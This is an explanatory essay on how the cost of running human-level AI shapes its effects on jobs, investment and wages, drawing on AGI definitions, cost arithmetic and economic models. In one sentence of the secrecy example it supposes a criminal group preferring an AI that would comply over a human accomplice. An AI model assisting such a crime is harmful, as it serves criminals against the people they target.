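# Expensive and Cheap Human-Level AI: How the Cost of Running a System Changes Its Effects

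## What it means for a human-level system to be expensive or cheap

"Human-level" describes what an AI system can do, but many of its effects depend on what each unit of its work costs. A system that can do a skilled person's job will replace almost nobody if it costs a thousand times that person's salary, but it could replace a great many people if it costs a tenth of that salary.

A human-level system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person across nearly all fields. That definition contains no price. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a post on how many such systems could run at first, puts the case for caring about cost in an extreme form. If AGI needs so much computing power that only a few instances can run, the post argues, the world just afterwards "would be virtually unchanged". If hundreds of millions can run, the change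 would be sudden and would reach everywhere. For scale, the post compares a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to a doubling of the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. (Strictly, they would add about three quarters.)

Some effects of human-level AI need only one machine, so it probably goes too far to say that an expensive system would leave the world "virtually unchanged." *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, separates questions that apply at any price from those that depend on a low one. The first kind includes how people will react to a human-level system and whether it would use illicit means to get resources. The second kind includes the replacement of workers, very fast economic growth, and legitimate AI development speeding up into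 an "intelligence explosion," all of which require a machine about as cheap as a person. Steve Newman makes a similar distinction in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023). He writes that a few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon, while massive changes to the whole economy would take many millions of instances.

### Tokens, copies and a day's work

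Developers pay to train an AI model and then to run it. Training is the long computation that produces the model, and its cost is the same however much work the model later does. Inference is running the trained model to do work, and its cost recurs with every task. A training bill of $1 billion adds $10 to the cost of each day's work if the model does 100 million days of work, and $100,000 if it does 10,000 days. So whether a widely used system is expensive depends mostly on the cost of inference.

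Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge for using them by the million tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that *Claude Fable 5.2* reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to the model's product page. Rereading text that the model has already processed and stored costs $0.20 per million tokens. OpenAI calculates its bills by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results, according to one of its help pages.

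The unit cost of a system is the cost of having it do what a skilled person does in one working day:

*unit cost = tokens needed for a day's work × price per token*

If a day's work takes 4 million tokens at an average price of $10 per million, the unit cost is $40. When different types of tokens have separate rates, the unit cost is the sum of the cost of each type. For example, if Claude Fable 5.2 rereads 20 million stored tokens, reads 2 million new ones and writes 1 million in a day, the bill is $4 plus $16 plus $40, or $60. The written tokens account for two thirds of the bill, although they are the fewest.

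The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to determine than the price per token, which anyone can look up. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates the number in two ways. The first assumes that humans think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second uses software tasks with which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would need 800,000 to 8 million. At $10 per million tokens, the first method gives a unit cost of $2.40 and the second gives $8 to $80, a 33-fold spread for one model at one price. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* (2026), whose estimate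 of electricity demand depends on the same number, describes tokens per unit of useful work as "a currently poorly measured variable".

The number of tokens needed for a task also varies between models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI advertised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The cost of a task can therefore fall even if the price per token stays the same.

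A copy is one running instance of a model, working in parallel with others. How many can run at once is a matter of hardware:

*number of copies = available computing power ÷ computing power per copy*

A company with 100,000 chips set aside for inference can run 10,000 copies of a model that needs 10 chips, but only five copies of one that needs 20,000. In the short run, a larger budget does not help much if nobody has spare chips to sell. Companies use several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in 2025. By its very rough estimate, that was enough to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could do at the time.

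Both formulas include computation per token. A model that needs more of it costs more per token, and the same hardware can run fewer copies, so expensive systems are usually also few in number. Cheaper electricity, however, lowers the cost per token without increasing the number of copies the hardware can run.

A copy is not equivalent to a worker either, since it may be faster than a person and can run around the clock. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for twice the price per token. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its own researchers use AI agents, OpenAI counted 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure doesn't show how many people's work the agents did.

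Two more quantities, the total bill and the cost ratio, are easy to confuse with unit cost. The total bill is what a whole run or deployment costs, regardless of how much work it produces. A thousand copies at $40 a day cost $2 million over fifty days and deliver 50,000 days of work, while one copy at $40,000 a day costs the same over that period and delivers fifty days of work. Readers of a news story that gives only the $2 million can't tell whether the system is expensive in the sense that matters for jobs. The cost ratio is the system's cost for a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do it. A system that does for $40 what a person does for $400 has a cost ratio of 0.1, and a ratio above 1 means the person is cheaper.

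### Cost and price

So far "cost" has covered both what the operator spends and what the customer pays, which can differ considerably. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's models brought in $6.1 billion between August and December 2025, while the computing power to run them cost $3.2 billion. That is a gross margin of 48%, meaning customers paid about $1.90 for every dollar OpenAI spent on inference. This is an outside estimate averaged over everything OpenAI sold, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

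Scarcity can push the price of a system much further above its running cost. Suppose a copy costs its operator $20 a day to run, and the world's chips can run only 10,000 copies. Fifty thousand firms want one, and 10,000 of them would pay $500 a day or more. The price will settle near $500. The system is then expensive to buy even though it is cheap to run, and most of the difference goes to the chips' owners. Newman notes that the market ties price to availability in this way, so he prefers to forecast availability and cost separately and leave price out.

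The difference between the price of inference and the cost of providing it matters when companies publish figures about themselves. OpenAI reported that its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference a day "at API prices", the prices an outside developer would pay for the same tokens. OpenAI's own spending on chips and power for that researcher is presumably lower. But if chips are scarce, every token a researcher uses is one that OpenAI cannot sell, so the list price is a fair measure of what the company gives up.

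### Cost clauses in definitions of AGI

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that people use "human-level AI" both for a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost and for one that does so at the price of a human. The first could plausibly arrive years before the second, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. Yet people often imagine the two arriving together, Grace wrote, "seemingly for lack of conceptual distinction". The phrase in her title was one candidate for a better term.

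The AI Impacts page (last revised in 2022) asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level. It also considers how long the gap between expensive and cheap human-level AI might last, and concludes that it is hard to infer anything useful about the delay. Few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short gap, but some do, and an early system might also be very slow.

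Expert surveys have differed on whether to include cost in their definitions, even when using the same term. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), a survey from 2012 and 2013, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, regardless of cost. The first AI Impacts survey, with 352 researchers in 2016, used the term more strictly, for unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), explains that AI would have profound social consequences if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. Later rounds kept the cost condition, including the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future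 of AI* (2025).

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, included a dollar figure in its description of AGI. In 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that would shift its beliefs about AI, including its estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. It described AGI as a world in which, for any human who can do any job, some computer program can do the same job "for $25/hr or less". The fund would also have counted AI systems that transformed the world as profoundly, even if they could not do literally every job. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Open Philanthropy (2023), another large funder, ran a successor with a looser cost requirement. It defined AGI as AI that could quickly and affordably learn nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less".

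A system can be cheap relative to the human labour it replaces but expensive by a fixed dollar standard, or the reverse. A machine that does the work of a $200-an-hour lawyer for $50 an hour fails the $25-an-hour test, even though it costs a quarter as much as the lawyer. A machine that does a $10-an-hour clerk's work for $25 an hour passes, though no employer would save money by switching to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a generous ratio, allowing AGI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour.

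OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not include a price, and people can argue about whether existing systems meet it without considering one. When the commentator Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed without discussing the model's running costs, citing things it could not do, such as running a profitable vending machine.

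An example with invented numbers shows how these clauses affect a forecast. Suppose the first machine able to do every human job appears in 2030 and costs $1,500 an hour to run, its running cost halves every year, and the people it competes with cost $50 an hour.

| Definition | Cost condition | Hourly cost that meets it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | none | any | 2030 |
| Müller and Bostrom | none | any | 2030 |
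| Forecasting Research Institute | at most five times human labour | $250 | 2033 |
| Grace and colleagues | cheaper than human workers | under $50 | 2035 |
| Future Fund | $25 an hour or less | $25 | 2036 |

Two forecasters could agree on every fact in this story and still give dates six years apart, because one uses OpenAI's definition and the other uses the Future Fund's. Two people who both answer "2035" may also disagree sharply, if one expects an early invention that stays expensive for years and the other expects a late one that is cheap from the start. The expensive period is the time between the first human-level system and the first one that costs less than human labour. In this story it lasts five years. If the cost instead fell tenfold a year, to $150 in 2031 and $15 in 2032, it would last two years, and the choice of definition would hardly matter.

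Cost conditions explain only some of the differences between published forecasts. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task, and more cheaply, by 2047. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Their definition is easier to satisfy, since it allows five times the human cost and leaves out physical work, yet their date is later. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions. The 2026 panel had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after such a machine becomes feasible.

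The wording of a question can change the forecast dates even when the cost clause stays the same. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 50% date was 2116. They do not know why the answers to the two questions differ by about seventy years, but the cost clause cannot be the reason, because both questions include it. To measure the clause's effect, a survey would have to ask two random halves of a panel the same question, with the clause for one half and without it for the other.

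People also tend to drop the clause when they repeat a forecast. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI reported that half of the participants in a 2025 forecasting survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and quoted the full definition, including "more cheaply". In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project gave the same median year for what appears to be the same set of forecasts, but described the milestone as AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task. A reader of that version would think the 2030 forecast was for a machine that could do this at any cost.

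## The same worker at a million dollars a day, a thousand and ten

Suppose three AI systems do the same work, each producing in a day what one skilled software engineer produces. They differ only in what that day's work costs, which is $1,000,000, $1,000 or $10. These prices are invented, and the calculations that follow are not forecasts. An engineer who earns $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so the systems cost about 1,040, 1.04 and 0.01 times as much as the engineer.

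A company with a budget of $10 billion a year could run about 27 AI workers year-round at $1 million a day each, 27,000 at $1,000 or 2.7 million at $10. Twenty-seven workers make a small research team. The same budget would hire about 42,000 human engineers working 250 days a year, who would together work slightly more days than the $1,000 systems.

The United States still had about 135 million full-time workers in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed, Usually Work Full Time* (2026). The table's last column gives the yearly cost of a machine workforce of that size.

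| Cost of a day's work | Cost ratio | Workers for $10 billion a year | Yearly cost of 135 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 1,040 | 27 | $49,300 trillion |
| $1,000 | 1.04 | 27,000 | $49.3 trillion |
| $10 | 0.01 | 2.7 million | $493 billion |

World output in 2026 will be just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts. The most expensive workforce would therefore cost about 385 times that amount. If humanity spent its entire output on these systems, it would get about 350,000 of them.

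At $1,000 a day, the workforce would cost nearly two fifths of world output, or one and a half times the output of the United States. The total is so high because $1,000 a day is close to an engineer's wage, which is far above what a typical American worker earns. Paying all 135 million American workers $960 a day for 250 days would cost $32.4 trillion, almost exactly what the US economy produces in a year.

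At $10 a day per worker, the workforce would cost less than 0.4% of world output, and companies already spend more than that on AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. The midpoint, $730 billion, is $2 billion a day. That would pay for 2,000 workers at $1 million a day each, 2 million at $1,000 or 200 million at $10.

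Capital spending goes on buildings and chips that last for years, so it is only a rough yardstick for a yearly running cost. Customers' spending on AI models and the platforms to use them is a closer one. In July, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, projected that this spending would total $64 billion for the year. That amount could pay for 17.5 million full-time workers at $10 a day, or 175 at $1,000,000 a day.

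All these calculations assume that the price per worker stays the same however many someone buys, although a shortage of chips would raise it. They also leave out how such a workforce would change human wages, and therefore the $960 used for comparison.

Once a system is very cheap, the human time spent around it matters much more than the price of inference. Suppose an engineer spends an hour a day checking the system's work, which adds $120 to the daily cost at each price. This makes almost no difference to the million-dollar system, but the $10 system now costs $130 a day, and its cost ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.14. Cutting the system's price from $10 to $1 would then save the employer only 7%.

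### When the million-dollar worker is worth buying

Very few employers would pay $1,000,000 for a day's work that they could get for $960. Some would, though, and the conditions are fairly easy to state. A buyer should choose the machine if

*value of the machine's result − cost of the machine > value of the person's result − cost of the person*

and if the machine's result is worth more than it costs. (Otherwise the buyer should do without the machine.) With the engineer at $960, the most expensive system has to produce something worth at least $999,040 more than what the engineer would produce. The $1,000 system has to beat the engineer by only $40. The $10 system can do work worth up to $950 less and still be the better purchase, so employers might switch to it even if it were noticeably worse than a person.

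A valuable result therefore justifies buying the expensive system only when there is nobody left to hire who could produce it. Suppose a day's work on the design of data centres would save 1% of that $730 billion in capital spending, or $7.3 billion. If an ordinary engineer could find the same saving in the same time, the companies should pay the $960 instead. But if they have already hired every engineer with the right skills, and one more day of such work would still save $7.3 billion, then a million dollars for the system is a very good price.

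In other cases no person can produce the result. A human-level system still might, because it is skilled in nearly all fields at once, and no human being is. For example, a drug company's best compound might keep failing in trials for a reason that only someone with a specialist's knowledge of chemistry, immunology and statistics could see. A committee of three specialists might miss it. People may also have tried and failed, as mathematicians had with the Navier–Stokes problem before OpenAI's agents solved it in September 2026.

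Speed can justify the price too. If a fault stops a bank's payment system, the bank might lose $2 million an hour. A good engineer who needs eight hours to find the fault would charge $960, but the bank would lose $16 million in the meantime. A system that does the same work a hundred times faster would find the fault in about five minutes, and the bank would lose $160,000. Even after paying $1 million for the system, the bank would be almost $15 million better off. A system that cost as much but worked at human speed would save the bank nothing.

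The need for secrecy has a similar effect, because the risk of a leak lowers the value of a person's work. A company preparing a $40 billion takeover might need five days of financial analysis. If word got out and the target's share price rose by 5%, the purchase would cost $2 billion more. If using a machine instead of an analyst made a leak one percentage point less likely, it would save the company $20 million on average, and the machine would cost $5 million. The company would need to run the system on its own hardware or trust whoever runs it, since an operator can also leak. A group planning a crime has the same motive, because a recruit might go to the police. If the machine would comply, the group might pay far more for it than for a human accomplice.

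The last condition is that many people can use one result at no extra cost. Suppose the million-dollar system spends a hundred days improving the software that finds routes for drivers, at a cost of $100 million. If 500 million people use the software, the improvement costs 20 cents per user, and it pays for itself if each of them saves a few minutes' worth of petrol. But if an engineer could make the same improvement in a hundred days for $96,000, reuse is no reason to prefer the machine. When human engineers have failed or would take too long, reuse can make the result valuable enough to justify the machine's cost.

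Teaching mostly has to be repeated for each pupil. A tutor that costs $1,000,000 a day and teaches one child at a time costs $1,000,000 per child per day, no matter how many children want lessons. So people would probably use an expensive human-level system for software, designs, drugs and proofs, where somebody pays once and everybody can use the answer. Tutors, lawyers and accountants would mostly keep their clients until the price came down, even though the system could do their work.

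An expensive system might find a reusable method that halves the running cost of every copy, including its own. The developer could then afford twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. Whether the developer should use the system for this still depends on how it compares with the researchers the same money could hire, about a thousand of them at $1,000,000 a day.

### Three readings of "a million dollars a day"

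A system that costs "a million dollars a day" could be, for example, one worker who thinks at human speed, one worker who thinks a hundred times faster, or ten thousand workers who run at the same time. The bill is the same in each case, but it buys a different number of human-days. A human-day is the work that one skilled person does in a day.

| What runs for $1,000,000 a day | Human-days delivered per day | Cost per human-day | Cost ratio |
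|---|---|---|---|
| One worker at human speed | 1 | $1,000,000 | 1,040 |
| One worker at 100 times human speed | 100 | $10,000 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 workers at human speed | 10,000 | $100 | 0.10 |

Confusing these readings reverses the conclusion about jobs. If $1 million a day buys one worker at human speed, an engineer is about a thousand times cheaper than the machine and is in no danger of being replaced by it. If it buys the work of ten thousand engineers, who would cost $9.6 million a day, an employer with enough work of that kind has a strong reason to replace them all. Someone who reads about the bill and pictures a single very expensive employee would conclude that jobs are safe in the case where they are most at risk.

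A million dollars buys about 1,040 days of a human engineer's time, so the machine is cheaper if, for the same money, it does more work than the engineer would in that time.

The fast worker is harder to classify. It costs ten times as much as a person for the same amount of work, so few employers will replace people with it to save money. But it does a hundred days of work in one day, which is about five months of an engineer's working time. This speed matters most when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a task takes a hundred days of such steps. The fast worker finishes in one day for $1 million, and an engineer finishes in a hundred working days for $96,000. One of the ten thousand cheap workers also takes a hundred days, for $10,000, and adding the other 9,999 doesn't help because they have to wait for its results. The bank with the broken payment system would choose the fast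 worker, and nearly everybody else would choose one of the cheap ones.

The number of copies can mislead people as badly as the total bill. A developer might run ten thousand copies on the same problem for a day, at a total cost of $1,000,000, and keep only the one attempt that succeeds. If a skilled person would have needed one day to solve the problem, the copies together did one human-day of work for $1,000,000. Dividing the bill by the number of copies gives $100, which is only the cost of running one copy for a day. To find the cost of a human-day of work, one has to know how long people would have taken to produce the same output. Reports about large runs often give the bill and the number of copies but not this figure, perhaps because it is much harder to estimate.

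### The objection that price hardly matters

One could object to this arithmetic that the first human-level system would matter enormously at any price, because showing that such a system is possible would attract the money to make it cheap.

The first half of this seems right. At $1,000,000 a day, running one system for a year costs $365 million, or 0.05% of what the four large technology companies plan to spend on capital in 2026. A developer could show the system to the world without waiting for the price to fall. Governments would react, rivals would learn that the approach works, and people who had called such a machine impossible would have to change their minds.

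But price still affects how long governments and workers have to prepare after the demonstration. If the system costs $1,000,000 a day, they have until the price falls. If it costs $10 a day, only the time needed to find enough chips and reorganise the work delays the replacement of workers.

The claim about investment is weaker, partly because investors have not waited for the proof. Gartner forecast in May that worldwide spending on AI would reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, 47% more than the year before. Its analyst John-David Lovelock called the construction of computing capacity for AI "the largest infrastructure project ever attempted by humanity". Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the four companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in two years. A demonstration could increase this spending, but more money does not always produce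 more computing power quickly. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft lowered its spending plans by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Investors also want their money back, and Chang describes them as watching closely for the spending to begin generating returns. Business customers seem to be growing more careful too. Gartner reports closer scrutiny of corporate AI budgets, and in its January forecast Gartner's Lovelock describes experienced organisations as favouring "proven outcomes over speculative potential". A system that costs a thousand times as much as an engineer has few customers. People would invest in it mainly because they expected it to get cheaper, so the price does matter to the investment.

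To use invented probabilities, suppose investors think there is a 50% chance that current methods can produce a human-level system. If one does appear, they see a 60% chance that it becomes cheaper than people soon enough to repay them. The chance that their investment pays off is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. A demonstration raises the first probability to 100%, which doubles the chance of success to 60%, so investment should rise sharply, as the objection predicts.

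Now suppose the investors had expected the first system to cost about $1,000 a day, and it turns out to cost $1,000,000. They have learned that such a system is possible, but if its higher cost halves the second number, from 60% to 30%, the chance of success is the same as before the demonstration, and the demonstration attracts no extra investment. If they had expected $10 million a day, the same demonstration would be good news about both feasibility and cost.

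The disagreement is about how fast the cost falls after the first system appears. If it falls tenfold a year, the million-dollar system costs about as much as the engineer after three years, and $10 a day after five. An investor might reasonably wait for that, and the objection would be mostly right. If the cost only halves each year, the system takes ten years to match the engineer and nearly seventeen to reach $10. That is a long time to fund a system that can do anybody's job but is too expensive to use for almost all of them.

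## Wages when every job can be automated but computing power is scarce

The comparison of three prices held the engineer's pay at $960 a day, but a machine that can do the engineer's job will affect what employers are willing to pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what wages would eventually be in an economy that has AGI but limited computing power to run it.

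### How the model works

In Restrepo's model, a person does one unit of a given kind of work per day. Computers can do the same unit with a certain amount of computing power, which he calls α (alpha). For each kind of work,

*units of work done = days of human labour + (computing power used ÷ α)*

If α for bookkeeping is 5, then ten people and 100 units of computing power together do 30 days' worth of bookkeeping.

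Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that α becomes finite (though possibly enormous) for every kind of work and eventually settles at a fixed value. The assumption covers physical work, for which "computing power" means computing and energy combined. It also covers work like therapy, where people may prefer a human, because Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch.

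He also assumes that total computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end, and that markets are competitive. Each unit of computing power therefore goes to the work where it adds most to output, and workers and owners of computing power earn what their labor and computing power add.

The model has two kinds of work. Work is a *bottleneck* if output cannot keep growing unless people or computers do ever more of that work, or its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, food, logistics and science as examples. Work is *accessory* if output can grow forever while both the amount of the work and its value stay bounded. His examples include crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics. ("Accessory" is the term in Restrepo's draft of July 2025. The October version calls the same work "supplementary".)

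Computers end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If they produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries, growing computing power would make energy plentiful while the number of deliveries stayed the same. One more delivery would become so valuable that somebody would use computers to make it. This seems to contradict Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which trading partners specialise in what they are relatively best at. Restrepo replies that when one partner is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

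### Why computing power limits pay

Let A be the value of what one more unit of computing power produces. When a worker does a job for a day, the worker frees α units of computing power for use elsewhere, and those units produce A × α. No employer will pay more than that, because computers could do the job for the same money. If the wage were lower, employers would hire people for the job and move their computers to other work, and this would push the wage back up. So for bottleneck work, in the long run,

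*wage = A × α*

Someone who can do several jobs should choose the one with the highest α, since it saves the most computing power.

Accessory work can pay less than the computing power needed to replace the worker would cost. If replacing a potter takes $300 of computing power a day and the potter earns $120, nobody will automate the pottery. But the wage cannot rise above $300, because computers would then be cheaper. In Restrepo's account, people keep doing this work because so many are already available that their pay is low.

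The table applies this to a worker who now earns $960 a day.

| Computing power to replace a day's work | Effect on pay of $960 | Long-run pay, bottleneck work | Long-run pay, accessory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | none | $1,000,000 | below $1,000,000 |
| $1,000 | none, but only $40 of room for a raise | $1,000 | below $1,000 |
| $10 | falls to $10 at most | $10 | below $10 |

The limit constrains the wage immediately only in the last row. Bottleneck work, by definition, becomes more valuable as the rest of the economy grows, so the wage in the first row climbs to $1,000,000 a day, the point at which employers find it worth spending that much on a machine. In accessory work, the wage might stay near $960 forever.

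The dollar figures have to use the long-run price of computing power. In Restrepo's model, that price falls while computing power is the main obstacle to automation. If the computing power needed to do a job costs $1,000,000 when AGI first appears, it may cost much less later, which would also lower the limit on pay for that job.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, puts current prices into a similar formula:

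*highest possible wage = productivity ratio × computing power per hour of AI work × rental price of computing power*

The productivity ratio is the number of hours of AI work that equal one hour of human work. If that ratio is 1 and an hour of AI work takes an hour on one H100 chip, which rents for $2 an hour, then people can earn at most $2 an hour on work that AI can fully take over. With other plausible values for a frontier model, Zhu gets limits between $1 and $10 an hour. These figures are illustrative because Zhu assumes how much computing power is needed and uses rental prices from 2024 and 2025.

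The limit on wages applies to tasks, not whole jobs. Zhu imagines a junior paralegal who spends 80% of the time on tasks such as extracting clauses and writing summaries, and a senior litigator who spends 70% on strategy, clients and court. Cheap AI lowers the paralegal's pay and may raise the litigator's, because the litigator's remaining work becomes more useful. Under the formula, a shortage of chips helps keep wages up, because the limit doubles if the rental price doubles. A tax on computing power would also raise the limit.

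### Gradual and sudden changes in pay

The cost of early AGI also affects how abruptly wages change. If computing power is scarce, employers automate each kind of work only once they have enough computing power to make the switch worthwhile. In Restrepo's model, this happens gradually. Workers in the affected tasks see their pay decline for a while and move to other tasks, while total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task, employers switch as soon as someone finds a method. The workers whose tasks are automated last lose the most. Their scarce skill may have earned them a large premium, which disappears when AI learns their final task. For example, an engineer's pay could drop from $960 to $10 overnight.

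The gradual version could take a very long time. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already automate. By its estimate, people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Labour's share of income

Suppose each of 100 workers can be replaced by one unit of computing power, which produces $500 of output a day. Each worker then earns $500 a day, however much computing power exists. Total daily income is $500 times the combined number of workers and units.

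| Units of computing power | Total daily income | Daily wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $500 | 50% |
| 900 | $500,000 | $500 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $5,000,000 | $500 | 1% |
| 99,900 | $50,000,000 | $500 | 0.1% |

Labour's share of income tends to zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing. Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but they fall far behind whoever owns the computers. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computers through a universal payment or treating computing power as a public resource.

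Labour's share of income could take decades to fall to 1%. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person takes as much computing power as a brain, replacing eight billion people would take about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations per second. For labour's share to fall to 1%, computing power would have to reach about a hundred times that, which is 10 million to a billion times the 2023 figure. At one doubling a year, that would take 23 to 30 years. It would happen sooner if AI needs much less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

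### Byrnes's trilemma

Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so his model does not explain how fast people will build chips when chips can do valuable work. Thompson and colleagues consider this an important gap. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts from that question in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) and asks what happens to the price of the chips, electricity and remotely operated robots that together do a person's work.

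Byrnes finds that two principles of ordinary economics lead to conflicting predictions about wages. Principle A is that there is no fixed "lump of labour". When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value. If the same is true of AGI, its price will stay high however many copies exist, and human workers will keep a well-paid niche. Principle B is that when demand for a manufactured product rises, companies make more of it and learn to make it more cheaply. If AGI is a manufactured product, its price will end up low, and people who compete with it will earn very little.

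Byrnes argues that the two principles together imply explosive growth. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 to make and does $1,000 worth of work a day, so it pays for itself in twenty days. If there is always more work at $1,000 a day, as Principle A implies, and the owners spend all their income on new chips, the number of chips doubles every twenty days as long as factories can keep up. Byrnes expects growth of far more than 100% a year. But that contradicts Principle C, the observation that the world economy has never grown anywhere near that fast. He concludes that many people try to believe all three principles, but nobody can do so consistently.

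One commenter replied that this can be explained by supply and demand, without a paradox. AGI increases both the supply of AI labour and the demand for it. The quantity will certainly rise, but the price could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which increase is larger. The commenter added that AI labour will have many separate markets and prices will move differently in each, which makes average human pay even harder to predict.

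Byrnes objected that this treats each change as a single shift after which the market settles. If demand for socks quadruples, socks are expensive until manufacturers build new factories, and then the price returns to normal. With AGI, new supply creates new demand, because AGIs can start businesses that need more AGIs. The price at any moment depends on whether supply or demand is growing faster.

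The commenter seems right that Principles A and B can both operate without contradiction. But the conflict with Principle C remains, because the quantity of AI labour rises quickly whether its price rises or falls. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* gets similarly extreme growth from a textbook model that starts with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, doubles their number every year and gives labour two thirds of income. The draft says output would then grow by a third each year, but the formula gives 59%. Since capital would grow too, Cunningham expects output to soon double every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

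Growth does not explode in Restrepo's model, mainly because he chooses the growth rate of computing power in advance and, without automated science, output grows exactly as fast as computing power. The model also builds in Principle A by assuming constant returns to scale. Doubling all labour and computing power doubles output, so there is always equally valuable work for the next unit of computing power to do.

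### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Byrnes guesses that running superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at today's prices. At that rate, an eight-hour day would pay less than 80 cents, and he concludes that people who had to compete at that price probably couldn't earn enough to eat. Another commenter pointed out that in an economy with 100 times as many AIs as people, unemployment across both groups could be 1% even with every human out of work.

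Restrepo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that total wages after AGI will be at least as high as in an economy without it. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone with no AGI and produced things the old way, they would make as much as their pre-AGI wages could buy. Competitive markets already get the most output they can from everyone, so the move could not raise total output. The group must therefore have been earning at least that much before it left.

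To see how this fits with a limit of $10 a day, suppose that every worker is a baker who makes 100 loaves a day, and that labour is the only cost. At a wage of $960 a day, a loaf costs $9.60 and a day's pay buys 100 loaves. If $10 of computing power a day can replace a baker, the wage falls to $10 and the price of a loaf falls to 10 cents, so a day's pay still buys 100 loaves. One of Byrnes's commenters made a related point by asking what units he was measuring the price in.

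The result changes if making bread also requires land. Suppose the wheat for 100 loaves grows on land that rents for $100 a day. Before AGI, the 100 loaves cost $1,060, so the baker's $960 buys 91 of them and the landowner's $100 buys nine. After AGI, they cost $110, so the baker's $10 buys nine and the landowner's $100 buys 91. If it takes twenty loaves a day to support a person, the baker can no longer live on wages, although the economy makes as much bread as before. If companies also want the land for data centres, the rent rises and the baker's wage buys even less bread.

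Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails in this case, when the no-AGI zone has to compete for other scarce resources. He adds that AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise, or at least not fall (in the example they always buy 100 loaves). That is little help to a worker who owns no land. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers are sure to benefit. They name rare earth minerals as another input that computing power cannot replace, and they point out that Restrepo compares against an economy with no automation, whereas today's is already partly automated. Even if his result holds, it concerns the total, so a paralegal could lose nearly everything while others gained.

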